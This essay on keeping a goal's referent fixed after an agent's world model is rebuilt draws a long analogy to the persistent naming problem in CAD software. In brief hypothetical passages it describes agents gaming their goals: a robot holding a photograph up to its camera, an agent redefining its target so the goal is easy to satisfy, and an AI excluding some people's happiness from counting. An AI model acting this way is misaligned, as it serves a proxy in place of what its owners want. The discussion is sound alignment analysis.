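# Keeping a goal's referent fixed when an agent's world model is rebuilt

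## Why a goal can lose its object when the model changes

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is any person or machine that acts to achieve a goal. Most agents of interest have a world model, an internal description of what exists and how it behaves, that they use to predict the results of their actions. Designers often define the goal by referring to something in that model. This works until the agent learns enough to replace the model. In the new model, the goal's original object may correspond to several things, to part of something larger, or to nothing. In any of these cases, the goal no longer determines what the agent should do.

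Engineers have faced a closely related problem in computer-aided design (CAD) for more than thirty years. When an engineer edits a machine part, the CAD program recomputes its shape and must then find again the edges and faces the engineer had selected. Failures are visible on screen and well documented, so CAD is a good place to study how a reference survives or fails when the model containing its referent changes.

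### A goal that points at item 4

Take a gardening robot. Its world model is a numbered list of the objects in one garden (1 the path, 2 the pond, 3 the lawn, 4 the hedge), each with a position and a height. The kinds of things and properties that a model can represent make up its ontology; this one has room for hedges but not for leaves or roots. The owner wants the hedge one metre high. The programmer turns that into a utility function, a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number saying how good it is by the goal:

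U = −|height of item 4 − 1 m|

A perfect hedge scores 0, and one that is 30 cm too tall scores −0.3. The "4" in the formula is a pointer, which is whatever the goal stores to pick out a thing in the model. Here the pointer is an index, but in other cases it is a name, a description or a query. The hedge is the referent, the thing the programmer meant the pointer to pick out.

Now the robot gets a better camera and builds a new model from the pictures. The garden hasn't changed, but the new list has eleven box bushes and some ivy, numbered from 20 upwards, and no hedge. The formula uses the height of item 4, and there is no longer an item 4, so it gives no number for any outcome. A robot that scores every outcome at −5 is at least indifferent between them, but this one can't compare trimming with leaving alone. A programmer could patch the formula to use the average height of the bushes or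 the height of the tallest, with or without the ivy. The original instruction doesn't specify which, because nobody had to choose while the hedge was one item.

The failure could also be harder to notice. If the new list started from 1 and the fourth entry were a climbing rose, the formula would still produce valid numbers, and the robot would cut the rose down to a metre.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this problem an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the whole model, and gave an example that is harder to fix. An agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

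One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same however the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about changes in the world. Any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it. For example, a robot scored on its camera's pictures of a neat hedge can do just as well by putting a photograph of one in front of the camera. This is a reason to define goals over things in the model, but then the goals have to be kept pointing at the right things when the model changes.

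### How a CAD program rebuilds a shape

Most mechanical design is done in parametric CAD programs such as SolidWorks, Onshape and Fusion. Hähnlein, Bernstein and Schulz (2024), in *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in CAD*, call parametric CAD the most widely used tool for manufacturing-oriented design. A design file is essentially a list of modelling steps. A typical step starts with a flat outline, either extrudes it (pulls it through space) or spins it around an axis to make a solid, and then adds that solid to the existing part or subtracts it. Each step has parameters, such as a depth of 40 mm.

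The program computes the shape from the list of recorded steps. It stores the shape as a boundary representation, which lists the faces, edges and vertices and records which of them touch. The program can work out from this boundary whether a point is inside the solid, so it doesn't store the inside separately. When the designer changes a parameter, the program runs through the steps again in order and generates a new solid. The list of steps survives the edit, but every face and edge is replaced, even those that look untouched on the screen. A rebuild is this replacement of a whole model by a newly computed one, which happens in CAD after an edit and in an agent after learning.

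The difficulty comes from steps that refer to what earlier steps produced. "Round this edge" and "draw the next outline on this face" both need a particular element as input. Designers want such references because they make the design adapt. Cascaval, Bodik and Schulz (2023), in *A Lineage-Based Referencing DSL for Computer-Aided Design*, show a groove that stays on its edge as the edge moves, where a groove at fixed coordinates would end up in empty air or in the middle of the part. Agbodan, Marcheix and colleagues point out in *A Topological Entity Matching Technique for Geometric Parametric Models* that rounding an edge removes it from the finished shape. The rounding step still needs that edge as input, so it has to store a name for the edge instead of the edge itself.

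Zou (邹, 2022) writes in *浅谈实体建模*, a Chinese survey of solid modelling, that this "persistent naming problem" was discovered in the early 1990s. According to the survey, commercial programs handle it by combining geometry, neighbourhood relations and modelling history using ad hoc rules, and they struggle most when an edit changes the shape a lot. The problem still had no systematic solution in 2022.

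### Why "edge number 7" fails

The simplest name for an edge is a number. A rectangular block with one round hole drilled from top to bottom has fourteen edges, twelve straight and two circular. Suppose the program numbers the straight edges of the bottom face first (front, right, back, left), then those of the top face in the same order, then the four vertical edges, and finally the circles. Edge 7 is the back edge of the top face. The designer wants that edge rounded, so the program stores "round edge 7".

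Later the designer moves the hole forward until it breaks through the front of the block and becomes a notch. The notch splits the front edge in two on both the top and bottom faces, and the hole's circular edges become arcs in the outlines of those faces. Two new upright edges appear where the notch meets the front face. The block now has eighteen edges, and the program renumbers them. The bottom edges take numbers 1 to 6, so number 7 is now the left half of the top face's front edge. The program therefore rounds that half-edge and leaves the back edge sharp, even though the back edge hasn't moved and is now number 11.

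The edit in this example is a topology change, a rebuild that changes the number of faces, edges or vertices, or how they connect. If the designer had only made the block longer, the numbering would have stayed the same and "edge 7" would have worked. Cascaval and colleagues make the general point that indexing is not invariant under topology changes. Autodesk, which makes Fusion, similarly tells programmers in *BRepEdge.tempId Property* that the number Fusion gives an edge is good only while the document stays open and nobody modifies the body "in any way".

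FreeCAD's *Topological naming problem*, a documentation page for a free CAD program, has a real case. The user stacks three solids, drawing the outline of each on the top face of the one below. The third outline is attached to "Face13", the top of the second solid. A first edit, which only turns the second solid to lie along another direction, does no harm. Then the user moves part of the second solid out beyond the edge of the first. The second solid recomputes correctly, but its top face is now "Face14", and "Face13" is a face on its side. The third outline follows the label, turns to face sideways, and the third solid fails. (The page describes version 0.19 of the program.)

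Because the first edit is harmless, a bad reference can go unnoticed for a long time. *A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling* (Cheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in AI systems that write CAD models from pictures. A CAD model with wrong references can have the intended shape at first and then change in unintended ways when someone edits a parameter. The paper therefore scores each design twice, once as built and once after increasing every extrusion depth by 10%. The same should hold for goals. A robot whose goal refers to "item 4" and a robot whose goal refers to "the row of box along the south wall" trim the same hedge every week for as long as the old world model lasts, so the owner can't tell from watching them which one will cope with the new model.

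### Naming a thing now and finding it later

It is easy to confuse the problem of naming a thing in the present shape, so that the name fits only that thing, with the problem of finding it again after the rebuild. Agbodan and colleagues include both in their definition of the problem, which is to name each entity at design time and then match it with something in the re-evaluated model.

"Edge number 7" names exactly one edge, but it doesn't tell us how to find that edge again after an edit. Other descriptions have the opposite problem. "The hole's rim" will probably still mean something after almost any edit, but it already fits two circles, one at the top of the hole and one at the bottom.

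Philosophers make a similar distinction. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) distinguishes synchronic criteria of identity, which determine whether entities are the same at a given time, from diachronic criteria, which determine whether an entity persists through change. A sapling and the oak it grows into are the same plant, while a log and the ash left after it burns are different things. Unlike the persistence of an oak, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants from it, which edge should count as the old edge 7 depends partly on why the designer wanted it round. The file may not contain that reason.

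### What a rebuild can do to the referent

A rebuild can leave a referent in one of five conditions.

| Outcome | In a CAD shape | In a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Same | The designer lengthens the block; each edge is still one edge. | The robot gets a sharper map, and the pond is still one pond. |
| Split | A new slot cuts the top face into two faces. | "Make people happy", once the model separates passing moods from satisfaction with life. |
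| Merged | Two blocks slide together until flush, and their top faces become one face. | "Photograph the evening star but never the morning star", once the model has one planet for both. |
| Absent | A deeper cut takes away the corner that a later step should trim. | "Do what God wants", for a believer who has lost the faith. |
| Duplicated | The designer repeats a hole four times, and a later step refers to "the hole". | "Guard the original file", once the model shows three identical copies. |

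Loss of faith is the usual human example. Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* describes a person whose motivations become obsolete, perhaps nonsensical, and who must rebuild their preferences to fit their new view of the world. Splitting and duplication call for different treatment, even though they look alike. When a face is split, taking all the pieces is often sensible because each is only part of the old face. But when a hole is duplicated, each copy is a complete candidate for the original, and an engineer who wanted one threaded hole probably doesn't want four.

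Commercial programs handle some of these outcomes. Besides its temporary numbers, Fusion has a more durable reference, the entity token. Looking up a token returns a list, according to Autodesk's *Design.findEntityByToken Method*. The list usually has one entry, but after a split it contains all the pieces, with "the most logical match" first, and if there is no match it is empty. SolidWorks has labels that behave similarly. For example, when a face is split, both halves inherit the original's label, according to SolidWorks' *Tracking IDs*.

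In the forum thread *After digging a hole in a bRep face of cuboid*, a reference to a block's face stopped working once the block had a hole in it. Ekins recommends using a token, and notes in a comment in the sample code that the resulting list could be empty or hold several faces. The code then checks that the list isn't empty and takes the first entry. This is reasonable for the question in the thread, but code like this treats a face that has split as if it were still the same face, and whoever runs it never learns that there were several to choose from.

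Cascaval and colleagues distinguish two ways for a reference to fail. A lost reference finds nothing although a fitting referent exists, while a spurious reference silently settles on something the user did not mean. In one of their Onshape examples, a designer trims the corners of a shape made of joined rectangles, and a change of height then buries those corners inside the solid. The designer would now want no trimming, but Onshape picks other points and trims there. The robot without an item 4 has a lost reference, if eleven bushes in a row still count as a hedge, and the robot cutting down the rose has a spurious one. Spurious references are usually worse, since a lost reference tends to stop the work and prompt somebody to investigate.

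Mistakes about what a term refers to also have different consequences when the term is part of a goal. *Reward splintering for AI design*, an essay on goals whose terms break down, discusses happiness in people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. Someone who is only describing the world and decides that these people lack "true happiness" has merely refined a definition. If an AI with the goal of increasing happiness makes the same decision, their happiness no longer counts toward its goal, and the AI may freely sacrifice it for other ends.

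### Where the comparison may break down

None of this shows that a method for CAD will work for agents. That has to be tested case by case, and at least three differences between CAD and agents could prevent a method from carrying over.

A CAD program carries out every modelling step itself, so it can record what became of each element. Agbodan and colleagues keep this history as a graph in which a face cut by a slot is linked to the two resulting faces. Retraining a neural network from scratch produces no record connecting its old internal features to the new ones. The size of the change is also harder to state than in CAD, where one can compare the faces, edges and connections before and after. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong put everything from arriving in a slightly different place to a change of ontology on one continuum.

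Another difference is that the FreeCAD user can see the third outline sticking out sideways and reattach it to the right face. Even in CAD, Cascaval and colleagues observe, silent failures force people to keep examining the output, which rules out programs that search through designs on their own. With a learned model, there may be nothing a person can examine. A programmer who assigns utilities by hand needs to understand the ontology, and de Blanc notes that programmers typically understand an ontology they designed, but not necessarily one the agent learned from experience.

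When an agent works out what its goal now refers to, it could be biased towards readings that are easy to satisfy. This will happen if it compares possible readings by how high a score it could reach under each. The gardening robot, for example, will conclude that "the hedge" was always the one bush that is already a metre high. A CAD program's rules for choosing which edge to round may be poor, but they aren't biased towards edges that are easy to round.

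## The rounded edge that jumps: naming parts by origin and neighbours

A rounding can end up on the wrong edge even after an edit that only moves a feature. Capoyleas, Chen and Hoffmann (1994) showed this in *Generic Naming in Generative, Constraint-Based Design* with a part they built in Pro/ENGINEER 12, a commercial CAD program. They extruded a rectangle into a block, cut a round slot across it by extruding a circle, and rounded one of the two edges where the slot meets the top of the block. Then they changed the dimension that positions the slot's centre. When the program rebuilt the part, the rounding jumped to the other edge.

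Capoyleas and colleagues couldn't say exactly what had gone wrong, because Pro/ENGINEER's naming method was a trade secret. But the edge that needed rounding is clearly hard to name, because the designer never drew it. The designer drew a rectangle and a circle, and the edge appeared where the slot's surface broke through the top face, so the natural description is "where the slot meets the top". However, a circle that sticks out above the block crosses the top at two points, and extruding the circle turns these points into two parallel edges. Both edges come from the same circle and the same side of the rectangle, so the description fits both.

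Marking the chosen edge doesn't work either, because the rebuild would discard the mark along with the edge. Calling it "the left edge" requires a fixed coordinate system, which Capoyleas and colleagues didn't want to assume in a design that the program regenerates from constraints.

### Names taken from the drawing

Their solution was a persistent name, a label intended to identify the same part of a shape before and after a rebuild. They built it from what the designer had drawn. The rectangle has corners v1 to v4, sides e1 to e4, and an enclosed area f. Extruding it turns each corner into an edge running the length of the block, which they call e(v1), e(v2) and so on, and each side into a face, f(e1), f(e2) and so on. The rectangle appears twice in the block, at the front and at the back, and the extrusion direction distinguishes the two copies. This gives names to all eight vertices,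 twelve edges and six faces. Each name also includes the step it came from, so that e1 of the block isn't confused with e1 of a later outline.

Such names don't depend on the order in which the program lists the edges. When the drilled hole became a notch, the back edge lost its number 7, but it would have kept a name of this kind. If the designer had made that block by extruding its base upwards, the edge would be the upper copy of the base's back side before and after the edit.

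The edges that appear where one solid cuts into another are harder to name because they don't come from any single line in a drawing. Capoyleas and colleagues label each of these edges Ie, for "intersection edge", and each new vertex at their ends Iv. They accept that these labels are not unique, and both upper edges of the slot are Ie at this stage.

### Telling the two edges apart by their neighbours

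The next part of the scheme describes an element by what surrounds it. The program treats the shape as a network in which faces, edges and vertices are linked if they touch, except that faces are not linked to vertices. Starting from an edge, it runs a breadth-first search, collecting everything one link away, then everything new two links away, and so on up to a chosen depth. For each distance, it counts how many elements carry each label. If two edges have the same label but different counts at some distance, the program can tell them apart.

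Capoyleas and colleagues use a slotted block as an example. In the drawing, e3 is the top side of the rectangle, v4 and v3 are its upper left and upper right corners, and e5 is the outline of the slot.

| Links away | Left edge of the slot | Right edge of the slot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ie | Ie |
| 1 | two Iv, f(e3), f(e5) | two Iv, f(e3), f(e5) |
| 2 | the other Ie, e3 front and back, e5 front and back, e(v4) | the other Ie, e3 front and back, e5 front and back, e(v3) |

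The immediate neighbours don't distinguish the two edges, because each edge ends in two intersection vertices and lies between the slot's surface, f(e5), and a piece of the top face, f(e3). But the slot has cut the top face into two pieces, and the left piece extends to the block's upper left edge, e(v4), while the right piece extends to its upper right edge, e(v3). This is the only difference between the two descriptions, and it appears only at distance 2. The program can then shorten the name to the path that distinguishes the edge, which for the left edge is "an intersection edge, next to a piece of the top face, which touches e(v4)".

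With this name, the rounding stays where it should, because the slot's left edge still borders the piece that extends to e(v4) as the slot moves along the top. If the slot moves so far left that it cuts e(v4) away, no edge fits the name, which is arguably correct because the rounded edge no longer exists.

The weakness is that neighbours can change as well. Suppose the designer goes back and bevels the block's upper left edge before the slot is cut. The bevel replaces e(v4) with a new face, and by the rules of the scheme the edges of that face are also labelled Ie. The left edge of the slot hasn't moved, but the path to e(v4) is gone. Comparing the full descriptions doesn't settle the matter, since each of the slot's edges now differs from the stored description in exactly one label. (A bevel added after the rounding would do no harm, because the program evaluates each name on the shape as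 it stood when the step that uses it was added.)

In such a case, a program has to fall back on matching, where it guesses which new element corresponds to an old one by comparing their neighbours, positions or histories. Chen and Hoffmann wrote a companion paper on how to do this. Describing elements by their neighbours also fails for very symmetrical shapes, such as a block with a ring-shaped hole, so the full scheme adds the direction in which each step swept its outline.

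Some ambiguities remain even then. If the step is a rounding or a bevel, the scheme applies it to every edge with the same name. This is crude, but the user can at least see an extra rounded edge on the screen. If the step is a dimension that needs one exact edge, the user has to define the dimension differently. Capoyleas and colleagues considered these ambiguities rare and often harmless. For example, a distance measured from a straight edge is the same for any other edge on the same line.

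### Kripac's nearest surviving ancestor

A name built from an element's origin goes all the way back to the drawing, even if most of the steps since then are unaffected by the edit. Kripac, who developed his method in a doctoral thesis in Prague in 1993, made use of those unaffected steps. Lequette (1997), in *Considerations on Topological Naming*, explains the method with a block that goes through three steps:

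1. The program makes a block with a top face F1.
2. A cut divides F1 into F2 and F3.
3. A hole goes through F3, and the face with the hole in it becomes F4.

A later step refers to F4, and then the designer moves the hole. If faces inherit labels from their origin, F2 and F4 both carry the label of F1, and the program has to examine their neighbours to tell them apart. Kripac instead keeps a graph that links every face to the face or faces it came from. The old graph shows that F4 came from F3. Since the edit affected only the hole, F3 also exists in the new graph, and the face that now descends from it must be the new F4, so the program doesn't need to examine neighbours. If the designer had changed the cut as well, F3 would be missing from the new graph, and the program would go back one step further to F1 and use neighbours to choose between its descendants.

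This works well when the edit comes late in the list of steps. It helps little with the rounded edge that jumps, because the edited step there is the slot itself. Kripac names only faces and identifies an edge by the faces next to it, so the program would have to find the left piece of the top face. Both pieces descend from the nearest surviving ancestor, the whole top face from before the slot, so the program would again have to compare neighbours to tell them apart.

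The graph also requires the program to keep every intermediate state of the shape, and during a rebuild the program needs both the old graph and the new one. In return, it can start recomputing from the first edited step instead of from the beginning. Mun and Han's *Identification of Topological Entities and Naming Mapping for Parametric CAD Model Exchanges* calls this graph method global matching, because it compares one whole history with another. Local matching compares the one selected element with every element of the new shape, which takes fewer computing resources but can be less accurate. Mun and Han also point out that Kripac never explained how faces first get their names, so his method needs something like the sketch-based names to start from.

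Later researchers refined both ideas. In *Identity propagation method for tracing alterations of a topological entity*, for example, Wang, Wu and Chen (2005) introduced another graph for tracing elements that split, merge or disappear. In their review of the field, *Mechanisms of persistent identification of topological entities in CAD systems*, Farjana and Han (2018) identified limitations in existing approaches and called for a new one that combines topology with geometry.

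### What the designer meant

Lequette, who worked on the same problem at the French CAD company Matra-Datavision, doubted that it has a general solution. The correct answer "ultimately lies in the mind of the user" who selected the element, and after a major edit even the user may be unable to find its counterpart. For example, a designer might replace the outline of an extruded solid with a completely different one. There may then be no fact about which new edge is the old one, so topological naming is not a well-defined mathematical problem. Lequette added that this difficulty shouldn't be exaggerated, since one can reasonably expect names to work only when the new shape is "topologically close" to the old one, although nobody can define precisely how close that is.

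The objection doesn't excuse the jumping edge, where any designer could point to the right answer. It has more force in Lequette's example of a merged face. The program merges two faces of a part that lie in the same plane, and the designer positions a slot by its distance from the merged face. A later change to another dimension moves the two faces apart, and the program could measure the slot's distance from either. The designer may never have had a preference, because there was only one face to click on. The scheme of Capoyleas and colleagues would choose the older face, because a merged face keeps the older one's name. But which face is older depends on the order in which the designer built the part, which may have nothing to do with where the slot should go.

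In another of Lequette's examples, a designer clearly wants to round all the edges where a rib, a thin reinforcing wall, joins the rest of the part. The program stores the names of the individual edges. When the designer moves the rib, it may touch different faces, and the old names may no longer match anything. According to Lequette, only the algorithm that creates the rib can accurately describe what the designer wanted, "the edges between the rib and the rest".

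Lequette concluded that the merged face carries too much information for its purpose and the rib's edges carry too little. A dimension only needs a plane, so it should refer to a plane that other dimensions control. A rounding around a rib needs a rule for selecting edges, such as one based on which step made them. Both failures therefore come from storing the wrong kind of reference, and better matching of faces and edges wouldn't have fixed either. But when the outline changes drastically, it isn't clear that any reference would have been right.

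### What CAD programs do now

The makers of commercial programs still don't publish their matching methods, but some of the names are visible in the files that record a user's commands. Mun and Han studied two of these file formats. CATIA, which is common in the car and aircraft industries, names elements by their topology, much as the academic schemes do. SolidWorks names them by their type and coordinates. Mun and Han also show a SolidWorks part in which the designer extends a slot until it goes through the whole base. This splits a rounded edge in two, and after the rebuild only one half is still round.

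FreeCAD is open source, so its method is public. Older versions used names such as "Face13", which caused the sideways outline described earlier. Version 1.0, released in November 2024, added an algorithm by a developer known as Realthunder. After each modelling step, the program now records in a history map which new faces, edges and vertices each old one was modified into or generated, and which old ones the step deleted. According to a comment in the code, one old object might create several new ones, so the map stores a list for each.

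The documentation lists three purposes for the algorithm. The most important is to find broken references and show an error at the step that caused them, so that the user doesn't have to search the whole design. The second is to suggest a replacement that the user can accept or change, which is possible in some cases, commonly with rounded and bevelled edges. The third is to repair the reference automatically, but only when the program has stored enough information for high confidence, because a wrong repair would leave the user searching for the source of the error again. FreeCAD's stated policy, "First, do no harm," deliberately turns possible spurious references into visible lost ones.

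The same documentation warns users not to consider the problem fixed. Automatic repair often works when a user changes a dimension beneath an outline drawn directly on a face, but it is less likely to work when the user adds or deletes a step in the middle of the design. The advice to attach outlines to fixed planes still applies. FreeCAD's *版本說明 1.0* (2024), the Chinese edition of the release notes, also says that later versions will have to improve the algorithm. FreeCAD's *Release notes 1.2* list one such improvement, better naming support for add-ons written in Python.

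### Machine-generated designs without names

The problem has returned in AI systems that generate CAD models. Many of them learned from DeepCAD, a dataset of 178,238 designs stored as sequences of outlines and extrusions. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *AI+CAD Data Representation Architecture*, argue that these sequences have no way to name a face or an edge, so no step can refer to what an earlier step produced, and that no amount of extra data can fix this. A bevel has to be a cut at fixed coordinates, and a simple instruction like "extrude up to that face" is impossible. Fan and colleagues favour a rival dataset, WHUCAD, but their point about DeepCAD follows from its format.

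*Pointer-CAD* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by having a language model select an existing edge while it builds the shape. The model outputs a list of 128 numbers, and the system takes the edge whose own list is most similar. This makes roundings and bevels possible, but it names an edge only in the present shape, and the paper tests generating designs from text, not editing them later. An earlier system identified each edge by the two faces that meet there. Qi and colleagues object that a pair of faces may not identify a single edge, which is what happens with the slot, and they call robust selection an open problem.

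Storing a position is simple but unreliable when the edit moves something. In *HistCAD* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a rounding finds its edge from a stored point whose coordinates don't change during the edit. *HistCAD* notes that the reference can then become unresolved or ambiguous, in which case the program can't carry out the rounding. Worse, the program could round the wrong edge. Suppose the slot's upper edges are 40 mm and 60 mm from the left end of the block, the designer rounds the one at 40 mm, and the slot then moves 20 mm to the left. The edges are now at 20 mm and 40 mm, so the stored point lies exactly on the wrong edge and the rounding jumps to it, as it did in 1994.

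Other systems match on several properties at once and fail rather than guess. *CADIR* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) transfers AI-generated designs into FreeCAD, Fusion 360 and SolidWorks, where it has to find each selected edge again. It stores a signature for the edge, including its type, length, centre and endpoints, and scores each candidate by how much it differs from that signature. If exactly one candidate is a near-perfect match, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the best candidate must have a low enough score and beat the runner-up by a set margin. If it doesn't, the system checks whether the edge has split or merged, and reports a failure if it finds no single valid answer.

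Liu and colleagues tested this on 294 edits to 100 transferred designs. When the designs referred to edges by number, 71% of the edits succeeded in FreeCAD and in Fusion 360, and 62% in SolidWorks. With signatures, the figures were 100%, 98% and 92% respectively. Part of the difference comes from the transfer, since the numbered version reproduced fewer than half of the modelling steps. The test also provides little evidence about the moved slot. A signature recorded before the move would fit the wrong edge perfectly, and by a large margin over the runner-up, because that edge now has the length, centre and endpoints that the right edge had before.

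*From Static Models to Editable CAD* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2026) selects edges afresh each time the shape changes. The system first builds the part without any roundings. If both faces that a rounding originally joined are still present, it then looks for edges that have the right direction and lie near the right feature. If the rounding fails on all the edges together, the system tries smaller groups, and if nothing works it leaves the part as it was. *CADDesigner* (2025) instead carries labels forward using the geometry software's record of which elements each step modified, generated or deleted.

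A goal could name the gardening robot's hedge in the same ways, as the row that grew from the plants set along the south wall, next to the lawn. But this works only if the new model still contains the wall and the lawn, or comes with a record of what they became. If the new model is different enough, even the owner may not know what should count as the hedge, and a better name wouldn't help.

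## Two edges that no description can tell apart

Sometimes two things fit the same description and no better description can separate them. Capoyleas and colleagues give an example in which a circle sweeps around an axis along the top of a block and cuts half a ring out of it. This leaves a U-shaped tunnel with two round mouths, both in the top face. Each mouth has a circular edge that touches only the top face and the surface of the tunnel. Swapping the two edges leaves the network of touching faces, edges and vertices unchanged. A program searching outwards from either mouth therefore finds the same labels at the same distances, however far it searches.

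A symmetry is a rearrangement of a structure's elements that leaves every recorded fact about the structure unchanged. If the tunnel lies much closer to the left end of the block than to the right, anyone with a ruler could tell its mouths apart, but that difference doesn't count because the network contains no distances.

### Why a longer description doesn't help

Caulton and Butterfield (2011), in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics*, prove that the problem is general. They define a symmetry as a permutation π of the elements (each element moves to one place, possibly its own, and no two share a place) that preserves every recorded property and relation. If the only recorded relation is "touches", this means that for all a and b,

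a touches b if and only if π(a) touches π(b).

Their theorem implies that if π carries x to y, every description in the recorded vocabulary that fits x also fits y. Every description, however long, is built from basic facts using "not", "and" and "there is something such that". ("Or", "if" and "every" can be defined from these.) So it is enough to check that each ingredient preserves this property: a statement is true of some elements exactly when it is true of the elements π carries them to.

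- Basic facts have the property by the definition of a symmetry. "a and b are the same element" has it too, because π never moves two elements to one place.
- If a statement D has the property, so does "not D". If D and E both have it, so does "D and E".
- Take "there is something that stands in relation D to a". If c is such a thing for a, then π(c) is such a thing for π(a). Conversely, if d is such a thing for π(a), then the element that π carries to d is such a thing for a, and this element always exists because π is a permutation.

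Every description therefore has the property, including any with one blank. If x fills the blank correctly, so does y, because π(x) = y.

A label on only one of the mouths would distinguish them, since swapping them would no longer preserve all the recorded facts. But a rebuild would discard the label, as it discards any other mark.

For finite structures, Caulton and Butterfield also prove the converse, that if no symmetry carries x to y, some description fits x but not y. The construction starts with a list of every recorded fact about all the elements, including which relations fail to hold, that the elements are all different, and that there are no others. A blank then replaces the name of x, and a variable introduced by "there is something" replaces the name of each other element. The result fits x. If it also fitted y, then sending x to y, and each other element to whatever fills its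 role in the description of y, would preserve every fact. That would be a symmetry carrying x to y, contrary to the assumption.

A boundary representation is finite, so a program can describe any of its elements uniquely by listing the whole shape, unless symmetry prevents it. Any topology change would make that description false, though, so it is not much use as a persistent name.

### Counting the symmetries of a cube

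Lequette points out that adjacency alone can't single out a face of a cube. Each face touches all the others except the one opposite, so a symmetry has to keep opposite faces opposite. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to rearrange the three opposite pairs and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to choose which pairs to flip, which makes 48 symmetries. At least one of these symmetries moves the top to any given face, so all six faces are alike in adjacency.

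Suppose the program can identify the top face. The top must stay in place, and so must the bottom, because it is the only face that doesn't touch the top. The other two pairs of opposite faces can trade places or not, and the two faces within each pair can swap or not, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 symmetries. If the program can also identify the front, the back is fixed too. Only left and right can still swap, so there are 2 symmetries, counting the one that moves nothing.

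The left and right faces each touch the top, bottom, front and back. More descriptions of this kind won't separate them, but orientation will. Suppose the program also records, for each corner, the clockwise order of its three faces as seen from outside the cube. Where the top, front and right faces meet, the order is top, right, front. Where the top, front and left faces meet, it is top, front, left. Exchanging left and right would reverse the order at every corner, so the exchange is no longer a symmetry. The right face is now the one that comes after the top and before the front in clockwise order.

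| Which faces the program can already identify | Symmetries with adjacency alone | Symmetries with orientation added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 24 |
| The top | 8 | 4 |
| The top and the front | 2 | 1 |

The 24 symmetries that preserve orientation are the ways to rotate a solid cube so that it fills the same space. The other 24 involve a reflection. Orientation alone can't distinguish the faces, because a rotation can carry any face to any other. The program can use orientation to identify the right-hand face only once it knows which faces are the top and the front.

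Measurements help only in part. A brick has the same adjacency network as a cube, and recording its three different edge lengths would distinguish its large faces from its small ones. But each face would still be interchangeable with the opposite one, whether or not the description also recorded orientation.

### When the test is too weak

A program can also fail to distinguish two elements that no symmetry connects. Capoyleas and colleagues use a neighbour test that counts labels at each distance. They note that it is a version of a known method for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, and that such methods fail on highly regular networks.

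The mathematician Robert Frucht described a suitable network in 1949. It has twelve nodes with three links each, and its only symmetry leaves every node in place. Yet if all the nodes have the same label, three of them have the same number of nodes at each distance: three at distance 1, four at distance 2, three at distance 3 and one at distance 4. One of these three has a neighbour that belongs to no triangle of links, while all the neighbours of the other two belong to triangles. By the converse theorem, some description also separates the remaining two.

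How a program should handle a tie depends on its cause. If the test is too weak, a better algorithm will resolve the tie from information already in the model, and asking the user would waste the user's time. If the tie comes from a real symmetry, no algorithm can resolve it without more information. A program can find out which is the case by searching directly for a symmetry that maps one candidate to the other.

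### What orientation adds

Capoyleas and colleagues add two kinds of orientation to their naming scheme. Local orientation uses the convention that someone walking along the boundary of a face, on the outside of the solid, keeps the face on the left. The boundaries of two faces that share an edge therefore run along it in opposite directions, and the program can record the direction for each face.

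Direction distinguishes the two upper edges of the slot in the earlier example. The top face's boundary runs front to back along the slot's left edge and back to front along its right edge. This distinction doesn't depend on the block's outer edges, so it still works after a bevel has removed the edge that the neighbour-based name relied on. The extra information is handedness (clockwise or anticlockwise), which adjacency leaves out but the boundary representation already contains.

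Local orientation fails for the tunnel because a circular edge has no ends to run between. Capoyleas and colleagues instead use feature orientation, the direction in which the modelling step swept its outline. As the circle sweeps round to cut the tunnel, it enters the block at one mouth and leaves at the other, so the program can label one edge "in" and the other "out". If one sweep produces more than two mouths, the program can number them in order along the sweep. If the sweep makes a full ring, this order is only cyclic. With four mouths, for example, the sequence in, out, in, out is the same starting from either "in", so the program can't determine which comes first.

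The sweep direction comes from how the designer made the tunnel. Someone who had only the finished solid couldn't recover it, since a sweep in the opposite direction would have cut exactly the same tunnel. A name that relies on this direction is therefore fragile. If the designer redrew the tunnel with the sweep reversed, the tunnel itself wouldn't change, but "in" and "out" would trade places, and a rounding on one mouth would jump to the other.

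### When it doesn't matter which one the program picks

An ambiguity is harmless if the utility function gives the same value to the outcomes of both choices. Suppose the tunnel is exactly in the middle of a plain block, and the designer wants one mouth rounded. Rounding either mouth gives the same part, because rotating the block by 180 degrees turns one result into the other. The program can therefore pick a mouth at random.

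The cube with a known top and front is different. Suppose it is a cabinet that needs a hinge on one side. The two possible cabinets are mirror images, so turning a left-hinged cabinet can't make it right-hinged. If the cabinet has to stand in a corner, one version may be useless. The model of the cabinet is symmetric, but the goal depends on a wall that isn't in the model. The tunnel can become a harmful case in the same way, for example if a hose has to reach one of the mouths once the block is bolted into a machine.

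Choices that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose a gardening robot has to replace one of two identical sprinklers and must first turn off the tap that feeds it. Each sprinkler has its own tap, and the taps are identical too. Either sprinkler will do, and so will either tap, but a robot that picks each at random will open a live pipe half the time. Caulton and Butterfield use a network of the same form to explain that a symmetry that moves an element must also move everything connected to it. Exchanging the sprinklers is therefore a symmetry only if the taps are exchanged too. Once the robot has picked a sprinkler, the taps are no longer interchangeable, and it should choose the one that feeds that sprinkler.

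Another option is to act on both edges instead of choosing one. "The mouths of the tunnel" describes the pair exactly, even though no description fits only one of them. A program can similarly round every edge with the same name, but only if the user would accept the rounding on all of them. A designer who selects one of two holes of equal radius may not want both enlarged.

### Black's two spheres

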